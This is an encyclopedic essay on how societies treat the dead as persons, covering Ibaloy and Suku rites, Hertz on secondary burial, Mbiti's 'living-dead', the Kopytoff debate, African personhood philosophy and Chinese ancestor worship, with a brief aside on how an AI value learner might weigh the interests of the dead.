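# Ancestors and the dead as continuing members of the community of persons

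## Ways in which a dead person can still count as a person

In many societies, families continue to count their dead as members. Relatives feed them, ask their advice, look after their bones and worry about their anger. An ancestor, in this broad sense, is a dead relative whom descendants treat as still having claims on them, and often powers over them. Anthropologists study what such families do and say, while philosophers have asked whether anyone can owe the dead anything.

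The Ibaloy, an Indigenous people of the mountains of the northern Philippines, say *Kalejo mengan* ("Let's eat") aloud before each meal so that the dead know about the food and can come to the table. At feasts the living eat the pork and rice, and the dead eat the steam that rises from the pots. *Exchanging with the Dead* describes a case that anthropologists filmed in January 2017, in which an Ibaloy family repaired its relations with two dead men. The father of the family had had a migraine and a cold for several days and had dreamed of his own dead father playing a gong. A ritual specialist told him that his dead son was making him ill and that he should exhume both the son and the grandfather. The son had died in a motorcycle accident, and in his tomb the family found damp clothes and a cracked skull. The father blamed the damp for his cold and the skull for his migraine. As the relatives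 were finishing with the bones, the grandfather's sister began to speak as the grandfather. He was angry that they had used the wrong burial sheet and left out part of the first funeral. He also wanted shoes, and the relatives noted the size. He threatened to carry one of them off if they did not correct their mistakes.

A family that calls its dead grandfather to dinner might do so out of good manners, affection or obligation, or as a precaution. The statement that he is still a person could cover any of these motives. "Person" is used here in a social and moral sense rather than a biological one. It means a being to whom others can owe something and who has a recognised place among them.

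### Four senses of the claim

People may treat the dead as persons in any of four ways. They may address the dead and care for them. They may believe that the dead have claims on the living, or that the dead act by blessing or punishing the living. They may also believe that a dead person still fills a role, such as parent, owner or elder.

Speaking to the dead and caring for them commits people to less than other ways of treating the dead as persons. *Death Where Is Thy Sting* (Social Science Space, 2016), drawing on Annika Jonsson's work, reports that about one in five people in Sweden say they have sensed a dead person or been in contact with one. Presumably few of them think they owe that person a sacrifice. Even regular ritual doesn't require a theory of where the dead are. The Tallensi of Ghana sacrifice to their ancestors as part of daily life, but according to Fortes, in *Some Reflections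 on Ancestor Worship in Africa*, their elders mostly answered that nobody could know where the dead were, though if pressed they would guess heaven or the earth.

A dead person can also have a claim on the living, which is a stronger way of counting as a person because the living can fail to meet it. Among the Suku of south-western Congo, every junior owes *buzitu*, honour or respect, to the older members of the lineage. Kopytoff, in *Ancestors as Elders in Africa*, found that juniors owed the same *buzitu* whether the older person was alive or dead. The dead also have obligations to the living. When someone falls ill, the head of the lineage and two or three other old men may go to a grave at night with mushrooms and palm wine. They ask forgiveness for whatever they have done wrong and scold the dead man for not looking after his people properly.

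The old men believe that the dead man can send the illness or lift it. But the dead can have powers of this kind without having claims on the living. Fortes summarises an account in which the Thonga of southern Africa distinguished ancestors, who had descendants to bring them offerings, from the childless dead, who were ghosts and could be a nuisance.

Whether a dead person becomes an ancestor can depend on the role they held rather than on affection. An Ashanti father in Ghana is close to his small children, and they are likely to remember him warmly, but he does not become the ancestor to whom they sacrifice. Because descent runs through the mother, that place goes to a mother's brother, and normally only to one who held authority in the lineage. Fortes concluded that an ancestor keeps the authority they had in life but not the rest of the relationship. Suku usage fits this, since the word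 *mbuta* covers older relatives both living and dead, and the language has no separate word for "ancestor".

Evidence that the dead count as persons in one sense is therefore not evidence that they do in the others. Someone who talks at a grave is addressing the dead, but a researcher has to find out separately whether she thinks she owes them anything or believes they can hurt her.

### Owing something to the dead

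Someone has an interest in how things go if events can be good or bad for them. The holder of an interest is the one for whose sake it counts, not everyone who cares about it. When a man is ill, his children may care a great deal about his health, but the interest in his recovery that belongs to him is distinct from their concern.

Someone who promises to water a neighbour's roses owes that duty to the neighbour, so only the neighbour has a complaint if the roses die. A duty concerning the dead could likewise be owed to the living. If a son keeps up his father's grave because his mother wants him to, he lets her down if he stops. But if he owes the upkeep to his father, he wrongs his father by stopping, and his father must in some way have interests. It helps to distinguish these cases by asking who has grounds for complaint when the duty goes undone and who can release people from it.

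Fearing the dead is different from owing them something, since a family may feed a ghost to keep it quiet without owing it anything. *Exchanging with the Dead* gives two main motives for the Ibaloy rites, and both are partly prudent. Families want to stop the dead from pestering them and making them ill, and they hope for health and luck. But the grandfather's speech was a complaint, and his relatives took it as one, which suggests they thought they had wronged him as well as annoyed him.

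Some arrangements are hard to classify. In early Greek and Roman law, as the historian Fustel de Coulanges reconstructed it in 1864, a son inherited his father's property and the worship of the family's dead together, whether he wanted them or not. A son legally released from the family cult also lost the inheritance. Fortes admired this account in *Pietas in Ancestor Worship* (1960) but conceded that some classical scholars thought it too conjectural. If Fustel was right, an heir may well have felt that he owed the rites to his father, but the rites also came with the property, so an observer could not have told from his conduct why he performed them.

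Ethnographic evidence cannot settle whether the dead really have interests. Western philosophers disagree over whether anything can be good or bad for someone who no longer exists.

### Biological death, social death and the time between

A person's place among other people may end before the body dies, at the same time, or years later. Simpson (2018), in *Death*, distinguishes an expired body from a dead person, who still has relations with others. Brennan, in *Social Death*, describes how some of the dead go on playing a part in social life, while in some societies people regard the old and infirm as socially dead before they die. The time of biological death is also open to dispute. Simpson reports Margaret Lock's finding that the American criterion of brain death fitted badly with Japanese ideas, in which life runs through every part of the body.

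The classic account of the interval between death and final burial is a 1907 essay by the French sociologist Robert Hertz, reprinted in his posthumous collection *Sociologie religieuse et folklore* (1928). Hertz noticed that his own society took death to happen in an instant, and that many others did not. They practised secondary burial, treating the body or bones a second time, months or years after death, to complete the passage of the dead. Using the Dayak peoples of Borneo as his main case, he argued that body, soul and mourners change state together.

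Hertz began with the body. Among the Olo Ngadju, a Dayak people, final burial usually came about two years after death, and sometimes as many as ten. Until then, the coffin stood in the house if the family was important enough, or otherwise in a small shelter of its own. The delay was partly due to expense, because the final feast, the *Tiwah*, required a great deal of food, drink and livestock. But Hertz thought the underlying reason was that the flesh had to decay first and leave dry bones.

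The soul was equally unsettled. It could reach the city of souls the day after death, but it had no proper place there and kept coming back to watch over the coffin. It remembered old wrongs and made relatives ill if they were slow to prepare its release. The living still had to provide for it. The Olo Maanjan, another Dayak people, brought the dead their usual meal twice a day. On Timor, nobody could officially name a dead rajah's successor until the burial, which could come thirty years later, because until then he was only "asleep in his house".

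A separate ban kept close kin from visiting others and from dressing or eating as other people did. A widow could not remarry. If a Dayak widow in Sarawak was unfaithful before the final feast, the community punished her for adultery as if her husband were alive. On the islands of Luang-Sermata, further east, mourners had to stay in their village, and they asked the dead man through a priest whether they might leave to collect what his feast required. If he refused, they waited four or six months and asked again. They evidently thought he could excuse them, as one would expect if they owed the mourning to him.

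The *Tiwah*, whose name means to be free of the ban, changed all three conditions at once. The family moved the bones to a shared tomb. Priestesses sang the soul into the city of the dead, where the older ancestors came to welcome it. The mourners bathed, put on ordinary clothes and returned to society.

Hertz argued that death destroys both the body and a "social being" that the group has grafted onto the individual. The group needs time to take that being out of the world of the living and give it a new place among the ancestors. He pointed out that the reaction to a death varies with the standing of the dead. A chief's death could cause panic, while that of a slave, a stranger or a small child might pass almost without notice. An Olo Maanjan child under seven went to the family tomb on the day of death, and the parents mourned for a week, against forty-nine days for an adult. Hertz allowed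 that the parents' private grief might be intense, but it was not obligatory. In some Australian groups, old men who could no longer take part in ceremonies were buried immediately, without the usual long exposure of the body. Hertz thought this was because they had already left social life. People who died by violence, in childbirth or by suicide often never joined the ancestors at all.

This account is powerful but has some weak points. Hertz worked in the British Museum library from the reports of missionaries and travellers, and he inferred what mourners think and feel from their rites. His theory also adapts rather easily to opposite cases, since it attributes the lack of a full ritual to too little feeling in the case of infants and too much in the case of suicides. Simpson objects that Hertz, like his teacher Émile Durkheim, writes as though society were itself an agent. The Ibaloy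 do not fit the pattern either, because their exhumations do not bring anything to an end. A family may hold the ritual many times, whenever a dead relative asks for it, and *Exchanging with the Dead* treats it as part of a continuing exchange. Hertz explains well how a dead person's standing changes, but he is less helpful on relations that continue afterwards.

### Five questions to ask of any case

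The natural place to look for the interests of the dead is in their needs. The Ibaloy dead want pigs, money, clothes and a sheet of the right rank, and the Suku dead like a particular forest mushroom. However, people may make an offering without any settled view about what it does for the recipient.

When people believe that the neglected dead can send sickness or spoil a hunt, it is hard to tell whether they keep up the rites out of duty or to protect themselves. People who keep up the rites while believing the dead can do nothing to them must have a reason other than self-protection.

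The dead need a living person to speak for them, and that person has interests too. The Ibaloy grandfather spoke through his sister. Among the Tallensi, a man can sacrifice to his father's line only after his own father has died, and he must then go through his father to reach the others. Kopytoff notes that the authority of African elders is linked to their closeness to the ancestors, so an elder who reports what the dead want has a personal stake in the message.

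The dead can lose their standing as persons. On the island of Roti, in Hertz's account, a cut palm leaf bearing each dead person's name hung under the roof. When worms and wear destroyed the leaf, nobody replaced it, and from then on the family made its offerings to that spirit outside the house. *Bones, people and communities* (Chénier 2009) describes a more physical way of losing one's name, in which the living mix the bones of many people until only a group of ancestors remains. Standing can also end because the living change their beliefs. Simpson retells Piers Vitebsky's work among the Sora of eastern India, who in the 1970s and 1980s talked with their dead through shamans. Decades later the young had turned to Christianity or Hinduism, and the Christian dead went to heaven, where nobody could speak to them. Many Sora found this very distressing and wondered what it would be like to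 die and not have their children speak to them.

Finally, some of the dead never get this standing, such as the infants and suicides Hertz discusses and the childless dead among the Thonga. Others are only partly excluded. The Ibaloy feed those who died by accident or suicide, but from separate plates, because these dead must not mix with the rest.

The same uncertainty arises in the design of artificial intelligence. A value learner is an AI system that works out what to aim at from evidence about what people value, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. The evidence includes what people say, what they choose and what they are willing to pay for. In an Ibaloy household, much of that evidence would concern a dead grandfather. The system could treat his comfort as something the living want, like a dry roof, or it could count him among those whose interests it should serve.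 As long as the family keeps up the rites, the system would help provide the same pig and the same burial sheet under either reading. Among the Sora, the two readings lead to different results once the living no longer want to talk to the dead. A system that counts only the living then has no reason to protect those conversations, while one that also counts the dead has to consider whether the dead have lost something.

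## John Mbiti's "living-dead" and the dispute over African ancestors

The young Sora stopped talking with their dead because they changed religion. John Mbiti thought that in Africa the relationship normally ends when the people who knew the dead person die too. Mbiti (1931–2019) was a theologian and Anglican priest from the Akamba people of Kenya. In *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), he called dead people the "living-dead" as long as somebody still remembered them.

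### Sasa, Zamani and the remembered dead

Mbiti began with time, which he described using two Swahili words. *Sasa* is the time people live in: the present, the near future and the past they can remember. *Zamani* is the deep past into which events eventually pass. Simuț (2016), in *Patterns of Ecodomy in Indigenous African Religions*, lists the nine verb tenses Mbiti used to mark out these periods, from the remote future to an unspecified time. Sasa covers the first seven and Zamani the last five, so events from earlier today or yesterday belong to both. An old man has a longer Sasa than a child because he remembers more, and a community's Sasa is longer than any one member's.

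Events move backwards from Sasa into Zamani, and Mbiti described death as a slow passage in the same direction. A woman who has just died stays in the Sasa because relatives and friends remember her and use her name. She may appear to them, mostly in dreams and to older family members rather than children. They put out food for her and pour drinks onto the ground as libations. Mbiti called these offerings "symbols of communion, fellowship, and remembrance" and denied that they were worship.

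Jomo Kenyatta, later Kenya's first president, had said much the same of the Gikuyu in 1938. Kopytoff quotes his comparison with a European family that keeps an empty chair at the table for a dead relative. Kenyatta explained that when an elder killed a sheep for the dead, he was giving them what they would have received as elders if they had lived. Simuț cites Anthony Ephirim-Donkor, who disagrees, holding that Africans do worship their ancestors and that worship is the proper way to remember them.

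A dead person has what Mbiti called personal immortality as long as someone who knew her is alive. He wrote that the living-dead are still people and have not yet become things. When the last person who knew her dies, her death is complete and she passes into collective immortality. Resane (2025), in *John Mbiti*, quotes Mbiti's description of the dead in this state as "myriads of spirits who have lost their humanness". A genealogy may still preserve her name, but Mbiti thought the name was empty by then because nobody could connect it with a personality.

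Mbiti also wanted to get rid of the word "ancestor" because it leaves out many of the dead whom families remember, including children, brothers, sisters and childless wives, who are nobody's forebears. Simuț takes him to have reserved the word for the forgotten dead, but that reading does not fit this objection.

### One grandmother, with dates

Suppose a woman dies in 1950, and the last person who remembers her, a granddaughter who was seven at the time, dies in 2026. On Mbiti's account, the grandmother is one of the living-dead for those 76 years and stops being one when the granddaughter dies. Her great-grandchildren, born in the 1970s, may know her name and a few stories about her, but they never met her.

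Mbiti put the usual span at four or five generations, which is rather generous by his own test. If the grandmother's generation is the first, the granddaughter belongs to the third, and a fourth counts only if the grandmother lived to know a great-grandchild. Perhaps he was counting stories as well as first-hand memories. A column about him in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard mentions what people who knew the dead pass on to later generations. If such stories are enough, the grandmother could remain one of the living-dead well beyond 2026.

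Under the strict test, the grandmother's standing depends on chance events that have nothing to do with her. If her granddaughter had died in a road accident in 1985, the grandmother would have lost her place 41 years earlier.

Now suppose that she had a childless sister who also died in 1950. Under Mbiti's rule the sister also joins the living-dead, because her nephews and nieces knew her. If the last of them dies in 1990, she has had forty years in that state. But her position is weaker throughout, because grandchildren are the most likely to have known a dead woman when they were very small, and descendants are expected to feed her. *Contribution of John S Mbiti to the study of African religions* (Mbaya and Cezula, 2019) traces this concern through Mbiti's later books, in which a person's memory survives through children who carry on the name. The theory therefore makes a woman's fertility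 a condition of her social survival, or close to it. Mercy Amba Oduyoye, a Ghanaian theologian, published a critique of Mbiti's views on love and marriage in 1993.

Other African cases fit the rule less well. The childless dead of the Thonga became ghosts, although brothers and neighbours must have remembered many of them, so being remembered was evidently not enough there. Personal memory is not always necessary either. In an essay for *African Systems of Thought*, which he edited with Dieterlen, Fortes defined an ancestor as a named dead forebear with living descendants of a particular genealogical class. The Tallensi keep such names in their genealogies and worship their ancestors by name, including some whom nobody alive can have met. Mbiti would have called these names empty, but the Tallensi use them to decide who should attend a sacrifice.

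Simuț also describes the work of Issiaka Lalèyê, a philosopher writing from a Catholic background, who distinguishes ancestors whom families call on by name from anonymous ones whom they address together. Malagasy families also honour forebears whose names have been lost. So what Mbiti saw as the end of a person's standing may only be a change in how others address her. Lalèyê adds a requirement that Mbiti's rule lacks, that only someone who has lived well and died a "good death" becomes an ancestor, however many people remember the others.

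### The Akamba evidence and the Christian vocabulary

Mbiti took his verb tenses from the languages of the Akamba and the Gikuyu, neighbouring peoples in Kenya. He had already worked out the fate of the dead in his research on the Akamba, which led to his book *New Testament Eschatology in an African Background*. According to an EBSCO essay on that book, the Akamba dead lose their individual personhood after several generations and join a general body of spirits in the *Tene*, the endlessly receding past. *African Religions and Philosophy* gives the same pattern Swahili names and applies it to Africa as a whole.

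Mbiti's most criticised generalisation was his claim that traditional African thought has a long past and a present but virtually no future, because events that have not happened cannot make up time. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that the Akan of Ghana speak readily about the distant future. Kanu (2019), in *Time in African Ontology*, concedes that Mbiti may have generalised too hastily. This concession could seriously weaken Mbiti's wider account of African religion, since he offered his concept of time as the key to understanding it, as Òkè (2005) points out.

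The rule about remembrance does not depend on the theory of time, however. A people with a rich vocabulary for the next century might still stop feeding a dead woman once everyone who knew her had died. Holding both ideas together is harder, because a woman who wants children so that someone will remember her is thinking several decades ahead, and Mbiti's longest future tense covered only some months. Mbiti's answer was that events in the natural rhythm of life, such as births and deaths, belong to "potential time". This makes his position consistent, but it makes his claim about the missing future much less striking, because most of what people in a farming village plan for follows a natural rhythm.

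Okot p'Bitek, a Ugandan poet and anthropologist, argued instead in *African Religions in Western Scholarship* (1970) that Mbiti and other African scholars had described African religions in Western and Christian terms, and so had found in them an omnipotent, omnipresent and eternal God. Resane reports that p'Bitek thought ordinary Africans in the countryside would not have recognised the result.

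P'Bitek's best-known example came from his own people, the Acholi. In 1911 Italian missionaries asked a group of elders who had created them. The Acholi language had no separate word for "create", so the question became who had moulded them. The elders eventually answered that it was Rubanga, the spirit they believed moulded people into hunchbacks by giving them tuberculosis of the spine. The missionaries concluded that Rubanga was the Acholi name for God.

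This charge is mainly about God, but some of it also applies to the dead. "Communion", "fellowship" and "remembrance" are words an Anglican priest would also use of the eucharist, and "immortality" is an odd name for a condition that ends after 76 years. Mbiti also had a theological stake in what finally happened to the dead. Mbaya and Cezula cite the Ghanaian theologian Kwame Bediako, who read him as treating the highest ideals of African religions as a preparation for the gospel. In 1971 Mbiti wrote that African ideas about last things lacked any goal, and that Christianity could make a radical contribution there. His account, in which the dead fade into anonymity with no resurrection to come, leaves a convenient gap for Christianity to fill.

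None of this shows that Mbiti misreported the Akamba. Kenyatta, who was not a theologian, had also chosen the word "communion", though he had attended a mission school and p'Bitek criticised him too. It is probably safest to trust Mbiti more on what people did for their dead than on what he called it.

### Kopytoff's dead elders

Kopytoff also thought that scholars had imposed a foreign category, but for him it was "ancestor" itself. The Suku use one word, *mbuta*, for older relatives both living and dead, and his argument from their case went beyond vocabulary.

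Before the dry-season hunt, every Suku man needs the goodwill of his elders. A young man goes to a middle-aged one, complains a little, asks forgiveness, and receives some white clay and a mild scolding. The middle-aged go to the old in the same way. The oldest men have no living seniors, so they take the same complaints and requests to a grave. According to Kopytoff, the Suku regard these visits as identical. His explanation also accounts for their apparent carelessness about graves. Any grave will do if its occupant was older than the visitors, and the Suku let old graves become overgrown because there is always a more recent elder to consult.

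Kopytoff then looked at other Bantu languages, the large family spoken across central, eastern and southern Africa. He listed eleven, besides Suku, in which a single term can cover both elders and ancestors, and five with separate but closely related terms. The best translation he could find was the French *les grands*, "the big ones", who may be alive or dead. He argued that English speakers find it natural for the dead to have mysterious powers, so they look for the source of an elder's power in his ancestors. But a living Suku elder can already curse a junior, which removes the lineage's protection from him. The elder keeps this power when he dies, so if his juniors "worship" him after his death, they must also have worshipped him while he was alive.

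If this theory is right, people whose living elders have little authority should take little interest in dead ones. Kopytoff thought this was true of the Tiv of Nigeria and the Nuer of what is now South Sudan. The Songye of Congo needed a separate explanation. Their living elders do have authority, but the dead are reborn in their grandchildren and so do not remain elders for long.

Remembrance matters much less in this account than in Mbiti's. If the grandmother in the example had been a Suku, she would have been senior to everyone alive in 2026, even if they had all forgotten her. Her childless sister would have been just as senior, although in formal matters the Suku mostly mean men when they speak of elders. Eventually, people would no longer have a reason to speak to one dead elder in particular.

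The replies went on for more than a decade. In *The authority of ancestors* (Kopytoff 1981), an exchange of letters with the sociologist Craig Calhoun, Kopytoff restated his thesis that Africans draw a sharper line between their own lineage and outsiders than between living and dead kin. Calhoun was willing to accept that as plausible, but he argued that an ancestor does something no elder can do simply by being older. When an event brings two groups of Tallensi together, they work out which lineages are involved by tracing both sides back to their nearest common forefather, a particular dead man. An older brother can't serve this purpose, because his juniors do not descend from him.

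The anthropologist James Brain argued from grammar. Bantu languages sort nouns into classes, somewhat as French sorts them into genders. In *The authority of ancestors* (Brain, Ruel and Kopytoff 1982), a further round of letters, he pointed out that the usual word for the spirit of a dead person, built on the root *-zim-*, is not in the class for living people and animals. Among the Luguru of Tanzania, a living elder may have an *mtsimu* but can be one only after he dies. In Swahili, the class that contains the word for such a spirit also includes the words for tree, river, mountain, god and prophet.

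Kopytoff replied that the translation of *-zim-* as "ancestral spirit" came from anthropologists. He had already noted that, on Brain's own evidence, the Luguru word could also refer to burial places, awe-inspiring places and unusually curious baboons. He also denied having said that Africans see no difference between a dead elder and a living one.

Brain's evidence shows that speakers can mark the dead as dead, and Sangree (1974), in *Youths as Elders and Infants as Ancestors*, thought Brain had ably countered a serious flaw in Kopytoff's case. The evidence does less to weaken Kopytoff's claim about conduct, because the Suku could have had several words for the dead and still owed them the same respect they owed the living.

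Malcolm Ruel's letter bears most directly on Mbiti. Ruel thought both sides had made too much of authority. He argued that the common Bantu root *-kulu* is about growing up, socially as well as physically. The Kuria of East Africa have one expression for a mature living man and a related word for a dead relative whom people commemorate. Both are "grown persons", and both owe that status to their juniors. A living elder is senior only in relation to the people around him, while a commemorated dead man has a more settled status but for that reason depends more on the goodwill and memory of the living. Ruel explained the role of remembrance without any theory about African time. He linked his interpretation mainly to eastern and southern Bantu cultures, which include the Akamba, so Mbiti may have described that region fairly but been wrong to extend his account to all of Africa.

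Nobody settled the argument. McCall (1995), in *Rethinking ancestors in Africa*, explains that the subject became marginal when anthropologists gave up the theory of stable lineages on which it rested, because new research showed how often African families had moved and regrouped. Zeitlyn, in *Ancestors in Africa*, finds it unclear whether the Mambila of Nigeria and Cameroon, with whom he worked, can meaningfully be said to have ancestors. Although the controversy faded, Alubafi and Kaunda (2019), in *Embodied ancestors*, still call Kopytoff's article seminal.

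### Persons by degrees

Philosophers took up a different part of Mbiti's book. In its introduction, quoted in the Dictionary of African Christian Biography's *Mbiti, John Samuel*, he wrote that to be human "is to belong to the whole community". Adeate says this idea laid the foundation for the now-dominant account of personhood among African communitarian philosophers, who explain individuals through their communities. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave that account its classic form in his 1984 essay *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought*.

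For Menkiti, people are human by birth but become persons gradually, as they learn their community's norms and take on its duties. A small child has barely started and an elder has gone a long way, while some people fail. As evidence he pointed out that English speakers can call a baby "it", and that many African communities mourn an old person at length and a small child hardly at all. (Hertz had noticed the same difference in mourning.)

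For Menkiti, the process of becoming a person continues after death. Flikschuh, in *Ancestral Existence and the Mind's Afterlife*, reads him as putting the ancestor, whose personhood has outlasted her body, at the top of the scale. As people forget her, she declines into nameless death and becomes an "it" again, like the newborn. Menkiti therefore rejected Mbiti's phrase "collective immortality". He argued that beings that are no longer persons cannot form a community, and that it makes little sense to call them immortal when nobody remembers them.

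On this view the grandmother's personhood began near zero in 1875, was high when she died in 1950 and was gone by 2026. It rose because she became wiser and more responsible, but it fell because other people died. If personhood is moral maturity, she did not lose any when her granddaughter died. If it is recognition, a cruel chief whom everyone remembers is more of a person than a good woman whom nobody does. Menkiti needs the community's recognition to follow moral achievement fairly closely, and nothing guarantees that it will.

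In *Tradition and Modernity* (1997) and earlier work, Gyekye objected that Menkiti confuses being a person with having a certain status. Someone must already exist to acquire habits, a character and a reputation, so these cannot be what makes her a person. When the Akan say that a cruel man "is not a person", they are reproaching him, and the reproach makes sense only because he is a person who could have behaved better. An infant has the capacity for moral judgement even though she cannot use it yet, and many old people behave badly. Gyekye accepted that communities give some people grander funerals than others, but he thought this showed how they ranked those people, not who counted as a person.

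A defender of Menkiti can answer that the Akan reproach supports him too, because it shows that people use "person" as a word of praise that someone may or may not earn. This seems right, and it suggests that the two men were partly talking about different things. Menkiti explains how someone gains a recognised place among others, while Gyekye is concerned with what makes it possible to owe someone anything at all, and he does not want a child to have to earn her claims on others. They disagree more sharply about the dead. Gyekye understood the Akan to believe that a person's soul, the *okra*, survives death in its own right, which would mean that the grandmother was still someone after she lost her place in the family in 2026.

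The more recent debate is about what kind of thing an ancestor could be. In *Menkiti's Moral Man* (2021), the philosopher O. A. Oyowe compares ancestors with money. A cowrie shell becomes money because people agree to treat it as money. Oyowe holds that a community similarly makes a human being into a person, and can keep that person in existence after the human being dies. This makes sense of the date in the example, because by 2026 nobody was left to keep the grandmother in existence as a person.

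Flikschuh objects that no believer thinks like this. Someone who pours a libation does so because she thinks the dead are there, and she does not suppose that her community makes them exist by intending them to. People can admit that money rests on agreement and go on spending it, but it is hard to see how a belief in ancestors could survive the same admission. Flikschuh's own father died about fifteen years before she wrote, and she sometimes feels that he is running along inside her when she goes for a run. She says she would stop believing in his presence if she thought the belief only met a psychological need.

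She proposes instead that the minds of the dead may really persist for a while as part of the natural world. She borrows from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argues that physics cannot account for consciousness. She suggests that if the mind is not reducible to the body, it need not end when the body does. She adds that a person's mind keeps growing while the body declines, until the mind "overtakes" the body and the person passes into ancestral life.

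Flikschuh calls this a sketch, and it has serious gaps. Even if physics cannot explain consciousness, consciousness may still depend on a brain. Many old people's minds fail before their bodies do. And if the grandmother's mind survived on its own, her granddaughter's death should not have affected it. Flikschuh takes the libation more seriously than Oyowe does, but she does not explain why the dead should fade as people forget them.

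People who say that ancestors exist appeal to what survivors remember. Adésuyì, in *The Elusive Ontological Status of the Ancestors*, thinks this reliance on memory is a reason for doubt, and he concludes that the ancestors' status is elusive. That is a fair challenge to anyone who treats remembrance as proof that the dead still exist, but it does not count against the more modest view that remembrance gives them a place in the family, whether or not they exist.

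Jaba (2024) compares Mbiti's view of time with that of J. M. E. McTaggart, the British philosopher who argued that time is unreal, and concludes that both neglected the possibility of an objective time that does not depend on events. If such a time exists, the grandmother's life occupies the years from 1875 to 1950 whether or not anyone remembers it. Western philosophers who base the interests of the dead on what they wanted while alive also have no reason to say that those interests end in 2026. If she wanted the family to keep her field, her great-grandchildren would still be going against her wishes if they sold it.

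## Chinese ancestor rites

Mbiti's living-dead depend on people who remember them. In Ch'inan, a village in northern Taiwan, a dead man could also depend on his land, because whoever took over his field had to feed him. The American anthropologist Emily Ahern described this rule in *The Cult of the Dead in a Chinese Village* (1973). Not everyone who dies in China becomes an ancestor. Families make their dead into ancestors through a long series of rites that begins at the funeral.

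### From the funeral to the altar

John Karl Evans, summarising Ahern, describes a Taoist ceremony on the evening of the funeral, in which the family bribes the earth god to help the dead person across a dangerous bridge into the underworld. They then burn a large pile of mock paper money, because the soul will need it for food and protection. A week later they make the first of seven weekly offerings, which include food and paper models of a house, a car, servants, televisions, an electric rice pot and lawn furniture. At the end of the seven weeks, the family burns the paper house and everything in it to deliver the goods to the dead person.

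Villagers believed that burning a paper house literally delivered it to an ancestor. Otake, in *Two Categories of Chinese Ancestors as Determined by Their Malevolence*, quotes a story that a spirit medium told Ahern about a family who accidentally knocked a piece off the roof of a paper house before burning it. Family members fell ill, and the family decided that rain was coming in on their ancestor. They burned a paper copy of the missing piece, and the trouble stopped.

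The dead person is in several places at once. Aijmer (2018) reworks the notes of David Crockett Graham, an American missionary who studied Sichuan, in south-western China, between 1911 and 1948. Graham recorded a belief in three main souls and seven lesser ones. After death, one main soul stayed in the coffin and another lived in the ancestral tablet, a plaque bearing the dead person's name where the family makes offerings. The third went to heaven or hell, or was reborn.

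In Sichuan the family first put a temporary paper tablet on a table in front of the coffin. A few days later they held a ceremony to coax the soul into its tablet. An official or a scholar had to complete the permanent tablet by writing the last strokes of the characters *shen zhu*, "spiritual lord", in red ink. From then on the family treated the tablet as if it were the ancestor himself.

Tablets usually stand in the main room of the house. In the part of eastern China that Aijmer's *Ancestors on High* discusses, families kept them on a platform so high up the wall that they needed a ladder to reach it. In the village of Shenjiashang, near Shanghai, each tablet gave one person's name, with the year of birth on the right and the year of death on the left. From time to time families removed some of the tablets, and they kept one general tablet for all these now unnamed ancestors. In Kaixiangong,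 in the same region, families had no general tablet, so an ancestor whose tablet they removed was lost. The practice in Shenjiashang resembles Mbiti's account of the dead, while that in Kaixiangong is closer to Menkiti's.

Families make offerings on set dates. In Kaixiangong in the 1930s, the women of the house marked the days of each dead person's birth and death, and the household worshipped all its tablets together at five festivals a year. Families visit graves mainly at Qingming, a festival in early April. They clear the weeds, repaint the lettering on the stone, set out food and wine, and burn paper money. They generally eat the food afterwards.

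Families hire a geomancer to choose a grave site from which the bones will bring good fortune to the descendants. *Anthropologists and Ancestors* quotes the British anthropologist Maurice Freedman, who wrote that the surest way to destroy a rival was to break open his ancestral tomb and pulverise the bones. The dead also have wishes about their burial. Otake retells Ahern's case of two Ch'inan brothers who planned a joint grave for their parents without consulting their other two brothers, who promptly stole the mother's bones. The Ch'inan brothers buried their father without her. Within a year or so, one brother's wife was ill and the other's chickens were dead, and the lineage concluded that the old couple were unhappy at being apart.

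A lineage, a group of families descended through men from one founder, might also build an ancestral hall. *Chinese Religion and Rural Cohesion* explains that close relatives worship dead people they remember, and that more distant kin, who need not remember them, usually take over once the close relatives stop. A poor village might have only a simple shrine to its founder, while a rich one might have an elaborate hall for him and other important ancestors. A lineage with money could therefore keep worshipping a man long after the last person who knew him had died. But he normally had to have been "socially mature", meaning married with sons. *The Revival of Tradition in Northern Anhui* mentions a man whom the Li lineage left out of a family burial ground because he had died young without descendants.

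### Ancestor to some, ghost to others

Most later researchers start from a scheme that the American anthropologist Arthur Wolf set out in his essay *Gods, Ghosts, and Ancestors* (1974). Wolf had worked in the Sanxia district of northern Taiwan, which includes Ch'inan. He argued that villagers sorted spirits much as they sorted living people, into officials, family and strangers. The gods were officials under an emperor. Tudigong, the earth god, was the local policeman, who spied on residents and reported to his superiors. Ancestors were the dead of one's own family line. Ghosts were everyone else's dead, especially those with nobody to feed them, and people gave them food mainly to make them go away.

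A dead man is an ancestor to his sons but a ghost to the family next door, who would want him out if he appeared in their house. Wolf wrote that the category of ghost "is always a relative one". This does not make the dead man any less of a person, since a living father also has claims on his sons that he does not have on his neighbours. But it does mean that a dead man whose family dies out may have no claims on anybody.

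In one Taiwanese village, people marked these differences by burning an even number of incense sticks for ancestors and an odd number for gods and ghosts. They also worshipped gods in temples, the dangerous dead in three-walled shrines, and their own dead in the main room of the house. But the dead could move between categories. Villagers in one district began worshipping a Japanese police officer, Seijiro Morikawa, as a god in thanks for what he had done for them, which fits Wolf's comparison of gods with officials rather well.

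A ghost could also try to become more like an ancestor. Otake quotes a woman whose son had gone mad. The gods told her that the spirit responsible was a brother of her father-in-law's wife, who had left no descendants. She promised him food and paper money twice a month and worshipped him outside the courtyard. He insisted on having his own tablet, inside the door. She said he could have it once her son had really recovered. She may have felt some pity for him, but she was clearly bargaining, and she did not talk as if she already owed him a place in the house.

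### Land and the duty to worship

In Ch'inan, the duty to make offerings to a dead man fell above all on those who had his property. In Ahern's account, a man who had married, fathered sons and left them land had the strongest claim to a tablet in the lineage hall. His sons had to worship him because they were his heirs. A kinsman or stranger who inherited from him took on the same duty, and the duty could also fall on someone who merely used his property. A father who disinherited a son also released him from the duty.

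This last rule suggests that the villagers thought a son owed the offerings to his father, since the father could excuse him from making them. But they may have seen the arrangement as just a bargain, which lapsed when the son got nothing from it. The same difficulty arose with Fustel's Greek and Roman heirs.

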